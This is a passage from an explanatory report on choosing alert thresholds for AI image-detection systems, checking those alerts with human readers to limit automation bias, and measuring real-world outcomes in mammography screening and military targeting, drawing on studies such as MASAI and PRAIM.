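A simple rule connects the threshold to the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a finding is real, C_FP the cost of a false alert and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of no alert is p × C_FN. Alerting is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

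Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the rule:

Alert when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the system should raise an alert whenever the probability of cancer is above 1%. If a false alert is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 80%. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general form of the rule and notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. The overseer needs only the ratio between the two costs, and can compare two tested thresholds without knowing any probabilities. In the launcher illustration, the looser threshold finds 20 more launchers and adds about 900 false alerts. It is the better choice if missing a launcher is more than 45 times as bad as a false alert (900/20). A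 commander should make that judgment rather than a software engineer.

Some technical methods for choosing a threshold include a ratio between missed cases and false alarms that nobody has discussed. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Swiss mammograms by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common method that gives a percentage point of each equal weight. Their data included 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, so one point of sensitivity represented 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity about 225 women without cancer. The method therefore treated one missed cancer as equivalent to about 173 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable, but a screening programme should choose it deliberately.

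### Where the cost rule stops working

The rule assumes that p is a real probability, but a system's score often isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a system on images of which half show cancer, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of cancer in that mixture, or odds of 9 to 1. In a screening population with six cancers per 1,000 women, the odds at that score fall to 9 × 6/994, or about 0.054, which is a probability of about 5%. Elkan proves that this kind of correction is valid if the prevalence has changed but the appearance of images with and without cancer has not.

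A new scanner or a different patient group breaks that condition. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees error rates when the probabilities are badly calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, however, that the scores need to be calibrated only at the threshold itself, because elsewhere it is enough to know which side of it a case falls on. An organisation can also replace the formula with the method described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which tries every threshold on labelled cases, adds up the cost of the errors and keeps the one with the lowest total.

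A harder problem is that false alerts and missed findings affect different people. When a mammography system raises a false alert, the hospital pays for an extra scan, and the woman may spend days worrying or have a biopsy she didn't need. When it misses a cancer, another woman may die. A hospital that counted only its own spending would make C_FN too small and set the threshold too high. The formula can't determine how much worry for many women equals one late diagnosis, so someone with the authority to decide that has to do so and record the decision.

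The harm from a false alert also depends on what people do next. In a clinic, it usually leads to another scan. An analyst who dismisses a false alert loses a minute, but if nobody challenges it before a strike, the strike may kill someone. Shabibi reports that the 2019 attack at Barisha, which followed a Maven detection, killed two farm workers on their way home and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. A higher threshold might not have protected the workers, because Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and a score for "vehicle" doesn't measure whether the people inside are lawful targets.

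The rule can also lead to indefensible decisions when applied to strikes. If a commander judged that missing a launcher was nine times as bad as bombing a family by mistake, an attack would be justified under the rule whenever the probability of a launcher was above 10%. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, however valuable it is. An agency can reasonably use the rule to decide which images analysts should review, but not which places to attack. Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that he wanted several overlapping sources behind an identification.

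### Using two thresholds

A system with a single threshold has to answer yes or no even when the probability is close to that threshold. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) instead sets two thresholds for a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and orders a test and acts on the result if it is between them.

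A computer vision system can work the same way, with a human reading in place of the test. It clears images with low scores, sends those with middle scores to readers and flags those with high scores. The two thresholds again depend on the penalties assigned to readings and errors. As an illustration, suppose the penalty is 1 for a reading, 20 for an unnecessary call-back and 1,000 for a missed cancer, and that the reader is always right.

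- Clearing an examination without a reading has an expected cost of p × 1,000. This is less than the cost of a reading when p is below 0.1%.
- Calling the woman back without a reading has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 20. This is less than the cost of a reading when p is above 95%.

Examinations between 0.1% and 95% go to a reader. Real readers make mistakes, which lowers the value of a reading, so this range should be somewhat narrower.

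Few screening examinations are likely to reach a 95% probability of cancer, so programmes tend to use the top band of scores to add human review rather than skip it. Vara's "safety net" prompts a radiologist to look again, and a Swedish trial used risk groups to decide whether one or two radiologists would read an examination. An intelligence agency could likewise send its highest-scoring images straight to an analyst.

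The lower threshold needs stronger evidence than the upper one because nobody looks at the cases below it. If it is set slightly too high, the programme saves more time and appears to work better, but it misses more cancers. *TRUST* (2026) notes that most studies of distribution shift focus on conventional measures such as AUROC. Those measures don't show how many cancers would fall below the lower threshold at a new hospital.

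### Why each site needs its own threshold

The thresholds set for Google's mammography system on historical data didn't carry over to later screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of the system at 12 sites of two London screening services, starting in late 2023. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using data from 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the system would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

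The system separated cancers from normal breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but the threshold was wrong for the new data. One likely reason was new equipment. In the team's older data, the system called back 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also come to call back a smaller share of women without cancer since 2016.

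The team then chose stricter thresholds, aiming to keep the system's call-back rate within two percentage points of the first readers' rate. The system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the first readers' rate was 4.7% at both services, so only one service met the target. The team had to rely on call-back rates because it didn't yet know which women had cancer. These rates measure workload but not missed cancers, and screening found only 73 cancers in the whole trial. A threshold that reduced alerts to a manageable number could also have missed more cancers, and with so few cases, the trial would have been unlikely to show it.

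A threshold can also fail by producing too few alerts. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tuned thresholds on NIH chest X-rays and applied them to CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. One network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUROC for that finding stayed above 0.82. A hospital might welcome the drop in alerts without realising that the system had almost stopped detecting the condition. A second network's sensitivity for partly collapsed lung tissue rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. A hospital may therefore have to adjust the threshold for each finding separately.

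Sites within one country differ too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 British machines and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels, though it didn't measure their effect on any AI system. In the Swiss study, Blum and colleagues found that the best threshold was 37 for the Siemens machine, 30 for the GE, 16 for the Philips, and 23 for all three together. Separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more cancers.

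Even so, the system missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, down from 12. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the software on some machines. They also chose and tested the thresholds on the same 130 cancers, so the improvement could be smaller on new patients.

For tuberculosis software, the World Health Organization advises programmes to decide what sensitivity they need and then find the score that achieves it locally. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, add that programmes should repeat this after a software update, because a new version can change performance. To find the right score, a programme has to test some people who score below the current threshold. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, many earlier studies offered people without symptoms a sputum test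 only if their X-ray looked suspicious. Those studies can't show how many more cases a lower threshold would find.

Even a carefully chosen threshold may not hold in live use. Pinelo and colleagues retrained their wave detector, fixed its threshold in advance and tested it on sealed data with a realistic share of waves. They required a sensitivity of at least 80%, and 92.7% of the alerts in the test were right. In live use, 79.4% of alerts were right and sensitivity was 66.9%. The system distinguished waves less well in live use than in the test (an AUROC of 0.933 against 0.993), so lowering the threshold could have restored sensitivity only by adding false alerts.

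## Designing the human check

After a threshold determines which images produce alerts, a reader still has to reject false alerts and notice what the system missed. How often the reader succeeds depends largely on whether the reader and the system make the same mistakes.

The share of cases that a reader and a system both miss depends on how much their errors overlap, as it does with two human readers. If the reader alone misses 20% of cases and the system misses 10%, both miss 2% when their errors are unrelated and 10% when the reader misses everything the system misses. These figures assume that the reader accepts every correct alert. If the reader dismisses some, the two together will miss more cases.

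A human reader and the system can make the same errors because some cases are hard for both, and because the system's output changes the reader's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert.

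### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but there was no such system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

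| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares ratings made with correct suggestions to ratings made with incorrect ones, without an unaided baseline, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving the ratings. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

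A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested a real product. Ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 mammograms without software, and again six weeks later with Lunit's. The set included 14 cancers that Lunit's software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. If a system missed 10% of all cancers and these rates applied, 2.9% of cancers would be missed by both the system and a reader working without it. That share would rise to 6.1% if the reader saw the system's output.

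The cause of the drop is less certain than its size. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on the missed cancers, 0.44 compared with 0.47. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, treats this as the explanation in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, but a 6% change in eye movements seems too small to account for the drop. The readers also called back fewer healthy women whom Lunit had wrongly flagged, which raised their specificity on those cases from 21% to 39%. They may have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round. A control group that read twice without software could have tested this.

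Other experiments also show an effect, though not in everyone. Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as normal, compared with 63% without the software. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without it. Each group supplied only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experience protects people.

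Many studies find that AI help improves accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, reports gains in readers' sensitivity of 3.6 to 13 percentage points on X-rays. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent less time looking at the parts of the breast that the software had not marked, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

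These results are compatible with automation bias. Of 100 cancers, a system might find 90 and a reader working alone might find 80. With the system's help, the reader might accept 86 of the 90 correct alerts and find 4 of the other 10, for a total of 90. The reader now finds more cancers overall but fewer of the ones the system misses. A hospital can reasonably introduce such software, but it shouldn't assume that readers will catch what the software misses as often as they did before.

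### Why accurate advice may not help

Readers can also fail to benefit from software that is more accurate than they are. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version released in 2023) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from Stanford. The team varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, and compared their readings with the averaged judgement of five chest specialists.

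The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the system's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The advice helped when the system was confident that disease was absent and did harm when the system was uncertain. Clinical history, which the system did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

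Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the system's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent. Suppose disease and no disease are equally likely at first, and a radiologist and a system each put the chance of disease at 70%. If they relied on unrelated evidence, the combined probability would be about 84%:

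(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84

But if both opinions are based on the same faint shadow, the second adds almost nothing. The radiologist's estimate should stay near 70%, because raising it to 84% would count the shadow twice.

The experiment used a model published in 2019, and a current one might give better advice. Readers could still count the same evidence twice, because they and the software look at the same picture. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train systems on information that people are not focusing on. Such a system might score lower on its own but be more useful to a reader.

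The effect of AI assistance also varies among radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the same project. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal, assistance lowered the average error of the one it helped most by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale and raised that of the one it harmed most by 8.9. The size of the system's errors predicted who would benefit, but years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools didn't.

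Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from the software either. Someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the next set, with or without software, so a careless analysis would overstate how much the software helped weaker radiologists. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. A hospital therefore has to test its own readers to find out who needs protection from wrong advice, rather than rely on seniority.

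Radiologists' behaviour also changes as they use a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the system's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the system was right, or stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are an imprecise measure of missed clots. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

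### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Military crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, Patriot missile accidents killed three people after an automated aid made an error and crews defaulted to automatic settings, as was their practice, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

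Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least AI background, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people easier to sway, although these figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones.

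In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The headline result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each person had done in practice rounds.

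Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping that answer isn't a rejection.

The cadets' result is encouraging for military training, but it doesn't show which part of their education helped, and the civilians took the test three years earlier. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as an analyst missing a launcher that the software failed to mark, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. No comparable experiment with professional imagery analysts appears to be public.

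### Whether readers lose their skill

A reader also needs enough skill to find the target without help. The main evidence that AI use erodes this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and software marks possible growths on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

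The study didn't assign procedures at random, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but the difference between before and after was not statistically significant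 after adjusting for differences between patients.

For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate but not against a smaller one. Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, concluded that it improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Since the studies disagree, a department that relies on its readers to catch the software's errors should have them read some cases unaided and track the results.

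### When the reader sees the output

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and calls this the easiest way to avoid anchoring on the AI's answer. The seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) used this order, in which clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. A record of these steps lets reviewers see when the AI output led clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis or correct a wrong one.

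The evidence that reading first prevents automation bias is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all answered before they received advice, and many still switched to a wrong answer. In one part of the Stanford X-ray study, 35 radiologists read every case first without the AI's probabilities and then with them. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign across their designs that the order affected accuracy. Reading first does guarantee an unprompted search if the reader makes a real attempt. A department should lock the first answer before showing the output, because a reader in a hurry could otherwise leave it blank or fill it in afterwards.

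Departments also have to decide whether to show the system's confidence. Thomas Dratsch, who led the 2023 mammography experiment, suggested to RSNA that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. The probabilities would have to be calibrated, and the evidence on how readers use them is mixed. West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch their answers when told that an adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the comparison group of civilians hardly responded. In the Stanford X-ray study, probabilities in the uncertain range made radiologists less accurate. A department could reasonably hide these uncertain scores until it has tested how its own readers use them.

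### Giving each case to a person or to the machine

The Stanford result led Agarwal and colleagues to a different design, in which most cases would go either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They calculated this split from both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's output with their own judgment correctly, many more cases would be suitable for a radiologist with AI help.

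A later fact-checking experiment reached a similar conclusion. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

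This design removes automation bias from the cases that people read alone, but leaves the cases the software decides without a human check. It therefore depends on the system's confidence being reliable on local images, and the Air Force's targeting tool showed that this confidence can be badly unreliable. The Stanford calculation also counts agreement with five specialists as success, so it can't reveal errors that the specialists share with the software. An organisation that won't let software close cases can still adopt part of the design by hiding the output on cases where its readers do better alone.

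### Measuring and strengthening the check

A department can measure how often readers catch the system's errors by planting cases with known answers in the queue. The most useful cases contain real findings that the system missed, because they test what readers do when the image has no mark. If a radiologist reads 5,000 examinations a year and one in 100 is planted, the department gets 50 tests a year. If the radiologist catches the error in 30 of them, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

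Planted cases may also help readers stay alert. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss targets more often when the targets are rarer. If software cleared half of screening examinations, cancer prevalence among the rest would still be only about 0.8%, up from about 0.4%. But *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with more cancers than usual can unconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls women back. A department should therefore plant few cases and check whether false alarms rise.

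Britain already tests its mammography readers with cases from a scheme called PERFORMS, as AuntMinnie reports, but the tests are separate from their daily work. Readers who know they are taking a test may search more carefully than usual. Planting test cases in the live queue avoids this problem, but the software has to withdraw each one before anyone contacts a patient or passes a target to the next stage. Direct evidence that planted cases reduce automation bias in either field is still lacking.

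A second reader helps most when that person sees neither the software's output nor the first reader's answer. Taib's unaided readers missed about 29% of the cancers that the software had missed. If two such readers made unrelated errors, both would miss 8% of these cancers (0.29 × 0.29). If they saw the software's output, each would miss 61% and both would miss 37%. Real readers' errors overlap, so the 8% and 37% figures are probably too low, but they show how much less a second reader can help when both readers have seen that the software marked nothing.

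Asking for written reasons costs less than adding a second reader. Pesapane recommends recording one line for every disagreement with the software, which would show after a year where the tool fails locally. But if only disagreement requires writing, agreeing is easier, and radiologists may feel further pressure to agree if they worry about how jurors would view them for overruling the software. It seems better to ask for a short reason in both cases, at least on a random sample. An auditor can check a reason like "No mass or calcification in either view" against the image, unlike "agree with AI." Dratsch told RSNA that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but whether written reasons have this effect on image readers is largely untested.

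### Calculating review time per case

All of these measures take time, and the time available is easy to calculate:

Seconds per reading = (readers × hours of reading × 3,600) / (cases × readings per case)

Suppose a clinic has six radiologists who each spend five hours a day reading mammograms, and 1,500 examinations a day that each need two readings. The radiologists have 108,000 seconds for 3,000 readings, or 36 seconds each. In Taib's study, median reading time was 25 seconds with no prompts on the screen and 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The clinic therefore has time for little more than an ordinary reading. If recording a first answer and a reason added 15 seconds to each reading, the clinic would need nine radiologists instead of six.

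People may take longer on each case in experiments than they do at work. Radiologists in the Stanford study spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient while filling in detailed probabilities. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, which covered ordinary practice at one hospital, treated chest X-ray readings longer than 51 seconds as outliers.

Readers can work quickly and still be careful. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists took about 66 seconds per X-ray without AI and 39 seconds with it, and their average score rose from 597 to 619. They read different X-rays in the two conditions and always used the AI second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A limit on cases per hour therefore gives readers time for a proper check, and planted cases can show whether they use it.

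For military targeting, it makes sense to start with how long a check takes. If finding out who is in a building takes one person ten minutes, a cell of 20 people can check 120 buildings an hour. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, and checking that many buildings would take at least 167 people. The headquarters should do this calculation for its busiest hour, because a daily average hides the periods when people have the least time. It also needs a rule for what happens when there are more targets than people can check. Unchecked targets should not move forward. A hospital in the same position can hold its remaining scans or send them to another site.

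### The dispute over human approval

Pesapane thinks radiology should train doctors "who are the reason the machines are safe." A system's accuracy varies with the patients and equipment, so someone has to judge whether to trust it in each case. Kahn and colleagues argue that training can teach officers to use AI advice without following it blindly.

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of military decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In medicine, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether readers and software reliably catch each other's errors.

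Part of the disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Let e be the system's error rate, r the share of its errors that the reader corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the reader changes to wrong ones. Approval reduces the total number of errors only if

e × r > (1 − e) × s

If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and the reader corrects half of its errors, human approval helps as long as the reader wrongly overrules fewer than about 5.6% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit drops to about 1%. As systems improve, readers have to become more selective about overruling them, or human approval will make the results worse.

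The best argument for human approval is that people can have information the system lacks. Clinical history made the Stanford radiologists more accurate, although the AI's advice did not. An analyst may know that a building became a clinic last month, which no improvement in recognising buildings from above would reveal. Taib's readers also caught 39% of the cancers that the software had missed.

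Sceptics can answer that this supports giving people separate information and enough time, not asking them to approve what is on the screen. The same readers had caught 71% of those cancers when they worked without the software. An organisation that counts the signature as a safeguard may also be less likely to re-read a sample of cleared cases. The sceptics seem right that approval is a weak safeguard when it rests on the same picture and a few seconds' thought, but human review is useful when readers bring independent evidence.

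The two kinds of error also have different consequences in a strike. If the approver can only refuse attacks, a mistaken refusal lets a real target go, while a correct one may save the people in a misidentified house. Human approval can therefore be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors, regardless of what the law requires. But it helps only if approvers refuse some strikes. A headquarters should record how many they refuse and why. If they refuse almost none, either the proposals are almost always right or the approvers aren't checking them. Planting wrong targets in an exercise would help show which.

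## Measuring results in real use

Even if a mammography system is accurate and its readers check it carefully, it may not help any woman live longer. It may find tumours that would never have caused harm, or the hospital may have no free appointments for the women it calls back. Accuracy measures how often the system and its readers are right, not the outcome for patients or for people near a target.

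Evidence on outcomes is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviewed 21 studies, of which only one was a randomised trial and none measured what happened to patients.

For breast screening, the most important outcome is death from breast cancer, but few of the women screened die of it, and usually only years later. Researchers therefore often count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some of these are tumours that readers missed, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. For military image analysis, the outcomes include surprise attacks, strikes on the wrong target, and civilians killed or injured.

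### The Swedish trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, an AI system. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

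In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's main results, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial.

| | With Transpara | Ordinary double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
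| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do in the Transpara group, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That implies they double-read only about 12% of that group's examinations.

### What a 12% fall means

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with Transpara. About 82 women in the Transpara group had interval cancers, compared with about 93 in the other group. With so few cases, chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 even if the software had no effect.

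The ratio between the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, that range runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers to about 32 more.

MASAI didn't have to show a fall, because it was a non-inferiority trial. Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin researchers fix in advance. This design suits software that saves a lot of work, since a programme might want it even if it finds cancers only about as well as before. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed.

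The result therefore supports the claim that Transpara roughly halved radiologists' reading workload without a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that interval cancers fell. Whether 20% was the right margin is a separate and partly moral question. At MASAI's rates, a rise of that size would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women, and a programme should decide whether it would accept that to save radiologists' time.

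A trial can also fail this kind of test when doctors appear to make better decisions with the software. PROTEUS assigned 2,341 patients at 20 British hospitals to heart ultrasound with or without AI, and measured how well doctors chose whom to refer for an invasive examination of the arteries. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports an area under the curve of 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the AI could have made decisions much worse, and the trial missed its target.

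### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

The rise in sensitivity in MASAI is statistically firmer than the fall in interval cancers, but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, sensitivity with Transpara would still have been about 78%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening.

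Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the other extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, after the follow-up ended, or never. A woman who is overdiagnosed, meaning that her tumour would never have troubled her, gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have surgery or radiotherapy because of it.

In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but some small invasive tumours grow very slowly. The next screening round should provide better evidence. If Transpara found dangerous cancers early, fewer should appear next time in the group screened with it.

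The types of interval cancer are also encouraging. The Transpara group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the other group (75, compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38, compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive results, not statistical tests, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

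MASAI also took place in one country and used one product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in the trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score didn't rise (44.5% and 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, a second radiologist reads any scan with the top score, so an update can change which scans get a second reading. The trial hasn't reported breast cancer mortality. Because its radiologists had both the scores and the marks, it can't show which of the two helped.

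### Germany's larger study

PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, included more than four times as many women but didn't assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For every examination, each of the two radiologists chose between Vara's viewer and an ordinary one. If either used Vara's, the examination counted towards the AI group.

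This design caused a serious problem because the control group ended up with more of the suspicious examinations. The radiologists' worklist showed which examinations the software had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those quickly in Vara's viewer and then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom and made it easier to discuss difficult cases with colleagues.

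Comparisons can be badly distorted when radiologists use the AI viewer more often for examinations the software has tagged as normal, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 women are screened and the software makes no difference to how many cancers radiologists find. It tags 60,000 examinations as normal, and these contain 10 cancers. The other 40,000 contain 590. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 90% of the examinations tagged as normal and half of the rest. The AI group then has 304 cancers in 74,000 examinations, or 4.1 per 1,000, and the control group has 296 in 26,000, or 11.4 per 1,000. The software appears to reduce detection sharply, although it had no effect.

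Eisemann and colleagues discovered the problem while they were still collecting data, and changed their analysis. For each examination they estimated a propensity score, *e*, which is the probability that those particular radiologists would use the AI viewer for an examination with that tag. They then weighted the examinations:

- weight in the AI group = 1 − *e*
- weight in the control group = *e*

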